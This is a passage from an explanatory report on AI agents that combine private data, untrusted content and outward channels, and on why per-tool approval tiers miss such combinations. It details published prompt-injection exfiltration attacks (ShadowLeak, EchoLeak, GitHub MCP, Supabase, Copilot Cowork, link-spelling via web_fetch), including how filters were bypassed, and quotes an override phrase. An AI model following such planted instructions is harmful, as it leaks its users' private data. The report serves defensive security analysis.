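# Dangerous combinations of tools held by one AI agent, and what approval should attach to

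## What are the three capabilities, and how do approval tiers treat them?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading what they return. People connect agents to their email, documents and the web because agents can do little office work without them. But if an agent can read private data, takes in text written by strangers and can send information out, a stranger can steal the data by writing text that causes the agent to fetch it and send it away. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). A common safeguard against harmful actions by agents is the approval tier, a rating that determines whether an action runs freely, needs a check or needs a person's consent. These ratings usually apply to one tool or action at a time, while the trifecta arises from capabilities that an agent holds together.

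### Agents, tool calls and sessions

A language model by itself only produces text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a model with tools it can use to act and written instructions on how to behave. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other government agencies, adds external data sources, memory and planning.

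These parts run in a loop. The user states a task, and the model either answers or writes a request to use a tool. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then picks the next step. The loop stops when the model answers without requesting a tool, or when it hits an error or a turn limit. A simple chatbot is not an agent by OpenAI's definition, because its model does not direct the course of the work.

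A tool call is one use of one tool with particular arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), part of a technical specification for connecting tools to models, uses a weather tool as its example. The tool's definition has a name, `get_weather`, a plain-language description and a list of required inputs, which here contains only the location. To call the tool, the model supplies the name and the argument "New York", and the tool returns the temperature and cloud cover. Because the model writes the arguments, anyone who can influence the model can influence the arguments.

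A model's context window is everything it can take in at one time: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier steps and the result of every tool call so far. A session is a stretch of work during which the agent keeps one context, so an email it read in the first minute can shape a web request it makes in the twentieth. A new session starts with an empty context. Meta's Rule of Two, a design guideline that Willison (2025) quotes in *Prompt injection*, also separates sessions by context.

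The specification with the weather tool belongs to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting tools from different makers to an agent. The US National Security Agency (NSA)'s guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard, and the project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The NSA paper gives the example of a travel assistant that draws on several tools and services to answer a prompt of a few words. The assistant works out where the user is, finds the nearest international airport, looks up visa requirements, recommends flights and compiles an itinerary.

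MCP matters here because it lets users give an agent a combination of tools that no single maker has reviewed, such as an email connector from one company and a web browser from another. An agent's session is also different from its connection to a tool. Earlier versions of MCP kept their own "session" between the agent's software and each tool server. The July 2026 version removed that session, but the agent's context still contains everything the agent has read.

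### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against the requirements of a job, and one candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system, because the model may treat part of the CV as an instruction even though the recruiter supplied it as data.

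Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, that developers have largely fixed. An attacker types database commands into a form on a web page, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database, which executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never executes anything that arrives as data. A language model has no such separation. It receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are small chunks of text, and predicts the next token. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that no complete cure will ever exist, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without authority can induce to use its own authority on their behalf.

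Developers label the text in a model's context to separate the user's words from tool output, and they train models to obey the user and treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how these labels affect four models internally. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, using identical passages wrapped in different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the labels' effects. When they labelled text that sounded like a user's request as tool output, the models still represented it mostly as the user's. The wording had more influence than the label, and in an attack the attacker chooses the wording. The four models were of moderate size, and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

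Telling the model to ignore all instructions in what it reads would not help much, because users often want it to follow some of them. For example, a user might tell an assistant to do what Anna asked for in her last email. The model has to judge from the text which requests carry the user's authority.

Newer models are better at telling their user's instructions from a stranger's. Willison (2026) reports a July 2026 test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Models still cannot reliably tell the two kinds of instructions apart, in the sense that nothing guarantees they will, but the failure rate varies a great deal from model to model.

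Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) recalls that he coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, and that people then took it to mean any bad prompt typed into a chatbot. In jailbreaking, the user tries to make the model break its maker's rules, for instance by producing a recipe for napalm, which embarrasses the maker. In prompt injection as Willison means it, the attacker is a third party whose text the model reads, and the victim is often the user. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss both as the model maker's problem. A firm whose assistant handles invoices can perhaps ignore napalm recipes, but prompt injection could let a stranger read its invoices.

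Some researchers separate the terms less strictly. Ye and colleagues, for example, count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's text imitates a source with more authority, such as the developer's instructions.

### The three capabilities

Willison's June 2025 post defines the trifecta by what an agent's tools make possible. One capability is access to private data, which is one of the most common reasons for giving an agent tools. For example, a tool that searches a person's documents provides it.

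Exposure to untrusted content means any way that text or images controlled by an attacker could reach the model. A tool that opens web pages creates this exposure, because anyone can publish a page. Content counts as untrusted if a stranger could have written it or could change it later, even if it is harmless now.

The remaining capability is an outward channel, which Willison describes as the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. Email is the obvious example, but Willison calls the possible channels "almost limitless" and includes any tool that can make a web request, load an image or even show the user a link to click.

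A web request can send information out as well as bring it in. To fetch a page, a program sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain other data. Search engines, for example, usually put the search terms in the address, after a question mark. Whoever runs the server can record every address that arrives. If an agent requests a page from an attacker's server and puts a line from a confidential document after the question mark, the attacker has that line, whatever page comes back. Loading an image works the same way, and attackers used images early on to get data out of chatbots.

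A single tool can supply more than one of the capabilities. A tool that reads email supplies both private data and untrusted content, because an inbox holds private correspondence and anyone who knows the address can send text to it. Willison's post mentions a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that supplied all three capabilities by itself. So whoever assesses an agent has to count the capabilities across everything it can do, rather than count its tools.

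Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three capabilities into handing over private data, and that removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. The trifecta covers only data theft, but an injected instruction can also lead an agent to do damage without leaking anything.

### How approval tiers rate a call

Approval tiers grew out of a broader worry that an agent might do something damaging, by mistake or because someone misled it. OpenAI's guide advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The rating can then trigger an automatic check before a high-risk action, or send the decision to a person. The guide lists cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments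 as examples of actions that need human oversight, at least until developers are confident in the agent.

Reduced to the consequence of the call itself, criteria of this kind produce a ladder like the following.

| Consequence of the call | Example | Typical treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Opening a document | Runs freely |
| Makes a change the user can undo | Renaming a document | Needs a check |
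| Makes a change nobody can undo | Making a payment | Needs a person's consent |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives tool makers labels for the same purpose. A post from the project explains that a maker can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside parties. The agent's software can use these hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. It may skip confirmation for a read-only tool from a trusted source, but show a dialog before a call to `delete_file` that lists the files it would delete. A tool without hints counts as capable of destructive changes. Because a dishonest maker can label a destructive tool read-only, the specification requires the agent's software to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted source.

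The November 2025 version of the specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that software show users a call's inputs before sending it, to prevent data leaks. Because these are recommendations, software that runs read-only calls without notifying the user still complies with the protocol.

Letting such calls run without confirmation is sensible. An agent that opens the wrong document wastes a few seconds of its user's time, whereas one that deletes the wrong document may destroy a week's work. Every confirmation takes some of the user's attention, and tiers based on consequences reserve that attention for calls where a mistake would do real harm.

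Some schemes take into account where a call reaches as well as what it changes. MCP's open-world hint records something similar, though its suggested use is mainly to prompt scrutiny of what the call returns. The Australian-led guidance goes further. The passage that Cybersecurity Dive quotes calls for human approval wherever errors would have serious consequences, and its examples are "network egress" (traffic that leaves an organisation's network), system resets and the deletion of critical records. Read literally, that would put every visit to an outside web page in the top tier, whereas a scheme based only on changes would put the same visit in the bottom tier.

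### An office assistant with three tools

For example, a company might give its employees an office assistant with three tools, which its developers have rated by what each call changes. `read_inbox` returns the employee's recent messages. `search_files` takes a search term and returns matching passages from the company's internal documents, and we assume the company's own staff wrote all of them. `fetch_url` takes a web address and returns the text of the page.

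An employee asks the assistant whether the prices in a supplier's latest email match the contract. The assistant reads the email, finds the contract in the company's files, opens the price list on the supplier's website and reports that the price of one item has gone up. All three tool calls are useful, and none of them changes anything.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward channel | Approval tier |
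|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Yes | Yes | No | Lowest: runs freely |
| `search_files` | Yes | No | No | Lowest: runs freely |
| `fetch_url` | No | Yes | Yes | Lowest: runs freely |

The developers applied their criterion correctly in every row. Reading messages, searching documents and opening a page don't change the inbox, the files or the website. `fetch_url` can send data out only because the model writes the address and can include data in it. Yet the assistant has all three capabilities and can use them one after another in a single session without an approval prompt. Should approval attach to the single call, the set of tools the assistant has, or the session in which it uses them?

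## How does an attacker turn the three capabilities into data theft?

To steal the company's data through the office assistant, an attacker needs an employee's email address and a rough idea of what the company's files contain. The assistant's ordinary tools are enough for the rest of the attack.

### The attack on the office assistant, call by call

Suppose a competitor of the supplier wants to know what discounts the company gets. It sends the employee an email that looks like routine business but includes a request for whoever handles it to look up the discounts in the company's contracts and then open a certain web page, with the figures added to the page's address. The employee may never open this email. Hours later, the employee asks the assistant the same question as before, whether the prices in the supplier's latest email match the contract.

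The assistant calls `read_inbox`, which returns the recent messages, including the competitor's. Someone reviewing this call alone would see an assistant reading its user's inbox at the user's request. The call changes nothing, and the task requires it.

The model then treats the competitor's request as part of its task. The attack succeeds or fails at this point, but an approval tier has no tool call to rate, because the model is only reading text and choosing its next step.

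The agent then calls `search_files` with a term such as "supplier discounts". The employee asked about a contract, so a reviewer would probably find the search unremarkable. Confidential figures are now in the model's context, but they have not left the company.

Finally, the assistant calls `fetch_url` with an address on the competitor's server that contains the figures after the question mark. The server records the address and returns a harmless page. The assistant then compares the prices and gives the employee a correct answer.

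Only this last call gives a reviewer much chance of noticing the theft. The tool's tier doesn't help, because it reflects only that opening a page changes nothing. The full address might help if the reviewer reads it and the figures are legible, but an attacker can have the model encode them to look like the random characters in many ordinary web addresses. To recognise the theft, the reviewer would need to know from earlier calls that those characters came from a contract and that the address came from a stranger's email.

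Researchers carried out almost exactly this attack, called ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with a Gmail account connected. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how visually hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit an attacker's web address with that data included in it. The request came from the service's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after learning of it.

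### One connector with all three capabilities

The office assistant's developers combined three tools, but a single connector can provide all three capabilities. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user who had installed only one connector, GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and anyone can read its pull requests, which are proposed changes to the project's files. The connector could read issues (untrusted content), read private repositories (private data) and open pull requests on public ones (an outward channel).

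Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security firm Invariant Labs set up a demonstration account with a public Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They planted instructions in an issue on the game and then, as the user, asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it into a pull request on the game, where anyone could read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

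Claude Desktop, the software Milanta and Beurer-Kellner used, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but they note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does. An approval tier based on consequences might also underrate the pull request because the user can undo that change by closing it, even though closing it does not take back what strangers have already read.

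GitHub could not fix this by patching its server, because the server's code worked as designed. Invariant Labs recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need, and proposed a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access tokens. This protects the data attackers can most readily exploit, but a scanner of this kind would presumably miss personal details such as a salary or a plan to move.

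Supabase, a database service, had a similar problem with a less obvious outward channel. Willison (2025) summarises the attack, which the security firm General Analysis published in July 2025. A developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets, using Supabase's MCP server. Customers write the tickets, so their content is untrusted. The server's account can read the whole database, including tables that customers may not see. It can also write to the database, and customers can read replies to the tickets they file. Instructions planted in a ticket could therefore make the agent copy a table of integration tokens, which are credentials for other services, into that same ticket. The agent does this by adding a row to a table in the company's own database, without sending an email or opening a web page.

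Supabase's read-only mode closes this channel. According to Supabase's documentation, which recommends the mode as a default, it runs queries as a database user without write permission and disables the connector's other tools that make changes. This safeguard against unwanted changes also prevents the leak, because the leak requires a write to the database. It would not stop a leak through `fetch_url`. It also doesn't stop the model from following planted instructions, so the data can still leave if Cursor has another tool that reaches the outside world.

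Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode. The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using classifiers to spot dangerous content, and found that both reduced the risk without eliminating it. It now advises never connecting an agent to a production database. This advice is sound but hard to follow for developers who have no other database, and Supabase acknowledges that many people who build software with AI work directly on their production database.

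### Leaks that approval rules missed

In the GitHub and Supabase attacks, the agent made a tool call that a careful user could have refused. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their mail and files, leaked data without such a call. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send email on its own. The data got out through the display of Copilot's answers.

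Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found this Copilot flaw in January 2025, and it is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker sends an employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves relevant mail and files, and the attacker's email may be among them. According to Willison, Aim Labs made this more likely by including passages on many subjects an employee might ask about, such as onboarding and leave. Instructions in the email make Copilot put sensitive data from its context into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, and the request for it sends the data out. The employee doesn't have to click anything and sees at most a broken image.

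Microsoft had anticipated such attacks, but each of its safeguards had a gap. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections, so Aim Labs worded the instructions as if for a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in a less common format. A browser policy allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings in June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and links in the overlooked format from external content.

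A year later, the problem in another Microsoft product, the agent Copilot Cowork, was an exception to an approval rule. Cowork works across a user's mail, files and Teams messages, and according to Microsoft's documentation it asks permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. But *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a May 2026 report by the security firm PromptArmor, shows that Cowork sent messages to the user's own account without asking, and that users had no setting to change this. The exception is unsafe even though the user already has access to everything the agent can read, because a message can contain an image stored on an outside server, which the mail or chat program requests when the user opens the message.

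The untrusted content in PromptArmor's demonstration was a "skill", a file of instructions that users can find online and add to Cowork. Five of its 81 lines were malicious. The private data came through Microsoft Graph, which gave Cowork access to the files the user could open. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork collected download links for recent files and put them into image addresses in a Teams message to the user. The links work without a login, so the attacker could download the files, which included financial and personal data. Cowork's activity log did not show the message's content.

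PromptArmor treats this as a risk in the product's design and names no specific bug for Microsoft to patch. It suggests that administrators block file downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file store. The block restricts access to the private data, which makes the stolen links useless, but it leaves the outward channel open. It also prevents people from printing or syncing the affected files, or opening them in desktop programs such as Word and Excel.

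Anthropic had a stricter rule for its Claude chat app, which can remember a user's past conversations and open web pages with a tool called `web_fetch`. To prevent the kind of theft in the office example, the tool refused addresses the model had composed itself and opened only those that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. In July, Willison (2026) described how the researcher Ayush Paul got around this rule using only links supplied by Paul's own website.

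Paul's site offered Claude a link for each letter and told it to reach the user's profile by spelling out the user's name. Each link led to a page with another set of links, whose addresses were one letter longer. Claude never composed an address, but the last one it opened contained the whole name. The site obtained the user's name, employer and home city this way.

In *The Read-Only Lie*, the blogger dyb calculates how much information such a channel carries. Choosing one of *n* links conveys log₂ *n* bits, so with 27 links on each page (26 letters and a hyphen), each request conveys about 4.75 bits. Around 30 requests convey about 143 bits, which was enough for the three facts. Each request adds only one character, so a reviewer who examined an early one would see an agent opening a link on a website. The later addresses spell out most of the name, but the agent found each of them on a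 page it had already opened, as the rule required. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It closed the channel by stopping `web_fetch` from following links on the pages it opens. Following those links had allowed Claude to browse websites with several pages.

### Why outward channels are hard to list

A tool is an outward channel if someone outside can observe any effect of its use. This depends on where the data goes and who can look there, which you often can't tell from the tool's name and description. Researchers have demonstrated at least the following channels.

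| Channel | How the data leaves | Product in which researchers demonstrated it |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | The agent opens an address that contains the data | ChatGPT Deep Research |
| Web search | The agent enters such an address as a search query | Notion |
| Image in an answer | The user's software loads the image from such an address | Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab Duo, Salesforce Agentforce |
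| Link in an answer | The user clicks on it | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Shared record | The agent writes the data where the attacker can read it | GitHub, Supabase and Atlassian connectors |
| Message to the user | The user opens it, which loads an image | Microsoft Copilot Cowork |
| Upload to an approved service | The agent puts files into the attacker's account there | Claude Cowork |
| Choice of links | The order in which the agent opens them spells out the data | Claude's `web_fetch` |

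The agent in Notion, a service for notes and documents, had a web search tool. Most people would think of such a tool as a way to bring information in, so it is easy to overlook as a way to send data out. Willison reports that in September 2025 Abi Raghuram found the tool also accepted web addresses. Hidden text in a PDF could therefore make the agent put a client list into an address and "search" for it.

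Some channels work only if the user unknowingly helps. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, fixed in July 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. Clicking the link sent the data out. Amazon closed a similar channel in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

An agent that can contact only a short list of approved domains can still leak data, because an approved domain can pass it to strangers, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. Salesforce's list for its Agentforce product included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers at Noma Security registered it and received customer data there. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a website where anyone can set up a page and log the requests it receives.

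An attacker can send stolen data out even through the vendor's own domain. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allowed web traffic only to listed domains, including Anthropic's. The attack in PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* gave the agent a key to the attacker's Anthropic account and told it to upload the user's files there, which was allowed because the domain was on the list. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had described this kind of upload a few months earlier in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*.

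dyb counts six published attacks on Anthropic's products between October 2025 and July 2026 and argues that the company closed one channel after another without changing the conditions that produce them. He compares them to covert channels, a term from a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson for paths that carry information although nobody designed them to. By this reasoning, the timing, number and order of an agent's requests could carry data too. He also argues that possible channels multiply faster than tools, because tools can combine. The Copilot Cowork attack supports him on this point, since neither the agent's message nor the display of images would have leaked anything alone. But six cases can't establish how fast channels multiply, and the slow ones matter mainly when the secret is short.

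### Why vendors usually close the outward channel first

Willison lists attacks on more than a dozen products from 2023 to early 2025 and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the outward channel. Vendors start there, even though outward channels are hard to list, mainly because the other two capabilities are harder to give up. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, writes in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* (2025) that the three together are "basically the point of AI agents". An assistant that can't read outside text, for instance, can't handle email.

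Untrusted content is also hard to keep out, because it can arrive through systems that look internal. In an attack that Zenity Labs published in August 2025, a stranger emailed a company's support address. The company's software automatically turned the email into a ticket in Jira, its internal task tracker, and a developer's Cursor agent read the ticket. The planted text could make the agent send an access token from the company's code to an outside website. Cursor replied that users should use only connectors that access trusted content. Willison considers this advice hard to follow, because attackers have many ways to get text in front of a model.

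Restricting outward channels, by contrast, often removes little that users would miss. Few people need an assistant's answers to load images from unfamiliar websites. GitLab now restricts the links and images in its Duo chatbot's answers to trusted domains, and Salesforce added a similar restriction after the Agentforce attack. Ordinary software can enforce such rules no matter how persuasive the planted text is. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, applies the same approach to outbound requests in general.

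Closing a channel does not prevent the prompt injection, so the model may still give its user a false answer or delete something. A vendor can close only the channels in its own product, not those that users add by connecting third-party tools.

### Demonstrations and known thefts

All the attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers, who generally used test accounts and reported what they found. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked against a product in commercial use, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* finds no evidence of a public ShadowLeak campaign against victims, and Supabase wrote in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through its connector.

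*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports four demonstrations of such attacks in about ten days of July 2026. In one, a malicious browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail by faking a mouse click. This attack exploits an ordinary software flaw and requires no prompt injection.

Strangers have also begun planting instructions on public websites. The security firm Forcepoint found ten such sets of instructions in April 2026, according to Particle News' *Researchers Confirm 10 Live Indirect Prompt Injections Targeting AI Agents*. Some were meant to make an agent delete files, send $5,000 through PayPal or reveal a secret key. Google scanned the web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. In July the security firm Zscaler reported websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency, according to Mascellino's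 *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). By August criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, concludes from the Google and Forcepoint findings that attackers now use the technique against working systems, and lists data theft among the results. The findings are counts of planted instructions, which show that people are attempting attacks but not whether any agent obeyed. In several of the examples, the attacker is after money or destruction, neither of which requires getting data out.

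In two breaches from September 2026, the agent was the intruder's tool, not a victim's own assistant turned against its user by a stranger's text. Townsend (2026) writes in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* that Spain's data protection agency is investigating a report that an AI agent logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records*, describes a single operator whose agents helped to break into 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 card records. Rules about which tools a victim's assistant may combine would not have stopped either breach.

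There is strong evidence that attackers can steal data through the three capabilities, but little public evidence that they have done so. The lack of known victims is only weakly reassuring, because these attacks leave few traces. The victim of EchoLeak would have seen a broken image, and in ShadowLeak the request would have come from a server that the victim's employer does not monitor.

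## Why can the danger of a tool set not be read off its tools one by one?

Reviewing each of the office assistant's tools more carefully would not have prevented the theft, because no single tool provides all three capabilities. When a harm requires several conditions at once, a set of tools can meet them all even if no tool does so alone.

Rating tools one at a time works well for harms that need only one condition to occur. A tool that deletes files can do so whatever other tools the agent has, so a reviewer who looks only at that tool will see the danger.

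### Rules with several preconditions

Spera (2026) states this point mathematically in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. In this framework, a system has a set of capabilities and a list of rules. A rule fires only when all its preconditions are present, and it then adds its results to what the system can do. Starting from a set of capabilities A, one applies every rule that can fire, then repeats this with the larger set until nothing new appears. The final set is the closure of A, or cl(A). A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capabilities.

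Spera's central theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden capability f, and one rule by which u₁ and u₂ together produce f:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

This could not happen if every rule had a single precondition, because one of the two sets could already reach anything their union could reach.

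Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Logic programming has had rules of this form since the 1970s, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges. Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents. The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular agent's tools fall under such a rule, which depends on what the tools do. Spera examined 900 recorded multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step with several preconditions. These were ordinary dependencies between steps, and Spera did not count harms.

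### The office assistant's eight tool sets

In Spera's framework, each of the office assistant's tools has a rule that adds the capabilities that tool supplies. A fourth rule makes data theft possible once all three capabilities are present.

Three tools can form eight sets, including the empty one.

| Tools the agent holds | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward channel | Theft possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
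| None | No | No | No | No |
| `read_inbox` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `search_files` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `fetch_url` | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| `read_inbox`, `search_files` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `read_inbox`, `fetch_url` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `search_files`, `fetch_url` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Someone who reviews the tools one by one sees only the three single-tool rows, which are all safe, and misses that three of the four larger sets are unsafe.

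A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of tools that becomes safe if you remove any one of them. The office assistant has two such sets, one with `read_inbox` and `fetch_url` and the other with `search_files` and `fetch_url`. The full set of three is unsafe but not minimal, because removing either `read_inbox` or `search_files` alone leaves it unsafe.

Minimal unsafe sets show which tools are worth removing. Removing `read_inbox` would block the email that carried the planted instructions in the attack on the office assistant, but an attacker could put the same instructions on a web page that the assistant reads with `fetch_url`. Removing `search_files` would protect the contracts but leave the employee's correspondence exposed. Removing `fetch_url` is the only single change that makes the assistant safe from this kind of theft, because both minimal unsafe sets contain it.

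Checking tools only in pairs can miss a dangerous combination. Suppose an agent has `search_files`, a tool that reads customer reviews from the company's own shop, and a tool that sends email. Each supplies exactly one of the three capabilities, so the full set is dangerous even though every pair is safe.

The number of possible sets doubles with each new tool, so twenty tools form more than a million. A developer can check an agent without examining every set by listing the capabilities of all its tools and seeing whether the list contains all three. Removing a tool from a safe set always leaves a safe set, so developers need to repeat the check only when they add a tool or when a tool changes.

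Spera states that deciding whether a given set of tools is a minimal unsafe set is computationally hard (coNP-complete). This appears to be a mistake, because one can check by computing the closure of the set and of each set that remains after removing one tool, and Spera's own algorithm computes closures quickly. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow when a harm has many preconditions, because there may be exponentially many of them. But with three preconditions, a minimal unsafe set has at most three tools, so an agent with fifty tools has at most 20,875 candidates.

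The check is reliable only if the developers know what capabilities each tool provides. If they overlook a tool's ability to send data out, as Notion's users might have done with its search tool, the check will pass an unsafe set of tools.

### Secure systems that leak once connected

Computer scientists met a similar problem when they tried to build secure systems out of secure components. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) studied whether systems that each protect secrets on their own still do so once connected. They may not, and *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley, McCullough and colleagues, 1996) gives an example.

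A hypothetical machine receives secret messages and can also send its own at any time. At some point it stops and publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent is odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about what the machine received, because the machine could have changed the answer by sending one more message.

If two such machines are connected so that each sends its secret messages to the other, and both stop at the same signal, every message between them raises both counts by one. If one machine then announces "odd" and the other "even", anyone who hears them can work out that at least one secret message came from outside. An inspector who examined either machine alone would have found no fault.

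McCullough also found that the problem can be avoided by holding each component to a stricter standard called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input must not change anything that affects how the system later responds to public inputs. McCullough (1990) explains in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* that systems that meet this standard still meet it when connected. McLean (1994) compared several other security standards in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* and found that more of them still held when one system only passed its output to the next than when the second also sent output back to the first. An agent resembles the harder, two-way case, since the result of any tool call can influence later calls to any other tool.

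So reviewing components separately can guarantee a safe whole if the standard is strict enough. For the trifecta, such a standard is very restrictive. It has to ban one of the three capabilities from every tool, because if the approved tools include a source of private data, a source of untrusted content and an outward channel, some agent could hold all three. In the office example, the least disruptive version would ban outward channels. The company would lose `fetch_url`, so no assistant could open the supplier's price list, even one without access to private data.

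### How many harmless skills form a dangerous pair

In *When Safe Skills Collide* (June 2026), Wang, Qian and colleagues measured how common such combinations are among skills, the packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. Their study, SkillReact, used 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. A program searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network or starting other programs. They then defined ten forbidden combinations. For example, reading files and sending data over the network together count as a data exfiltration risk.

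By this test, 869 skills were unsafe alone. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. When the program pooled the capabilities of the two skills in each pair, 47,075 pairs (22.25%) matched at least one forbidden combination. Most of these combined a skill that reads files with one that uses the network.

The program was designed to miss little, so it raised many false alarms. For example, it could register access to credentials because a skill's description said "no API keys needed". A pair can match several forbidden combinations, and the 47,075 pairs produced 78,878 matches. Wang and colleagues therefore checked a sample of 200 matches, 20 for each combination. Two language models judged the sample, and a human auditor then reviewed every match in it. After weighting by how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of all matches were real risks.

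The program flagged 22.25% of all pairs, and 18.2% of its hits survived the audit. Reading 18.2% as a corrected version of 22.25% would imply that almost one in five pairs of harmless skills is dangerous, which is far too high.

| Quantity | Share of what | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the program flagged | 211,575 pairs of skills that passed alone | 22.25% |
| Hits judged real after the audit | 78,878 hits | 18.2% |
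| Dangerous pairs, if a pair's hits are all real or all false | 211,575 pairs | 4.05% |
| Dangerous pairs, at most | 211,575 pairs | 6.78% |

The third value is the product of the first two. The last value follows from the estimate that about 14,400 hits are real, since every dangerous pair must have at least one real hit. Both depend on a small sample (the 95% confidence interval for the 18.2% is 11.3% to 27.4%) and on a single auditor, who saw the language models' verdicts before deciding.

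A 4% rate of dangerous pairs adds up for a user with many skills. Twenty skills form 190 pairs, so twenty picked at random from the 651 would include seven or eight dangerous pairs on average. Real users don't choose at random, so their number could be higher or lower.

Wang and colleagues treat untrusted content as the way an attack reaches the agent, not as a capability of a skill, so their ten combinations do not include it. Their figures therefore estimate how often two skills give an attacker a combination to exploit, assuming the attacker can reach the agent.

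### What the model contributes

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would act on such combinations, and one result seems at first to contradict the rest of the study. They asked six models from different makers to download a file and run it, a common way to install malware, and changed only the skills described in the prompt. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials when the prompt described a pair of skills with the necessary capabilities, in 12 of 18 when it described an unrelated pair, and in 17 of 18 when it described no skills.

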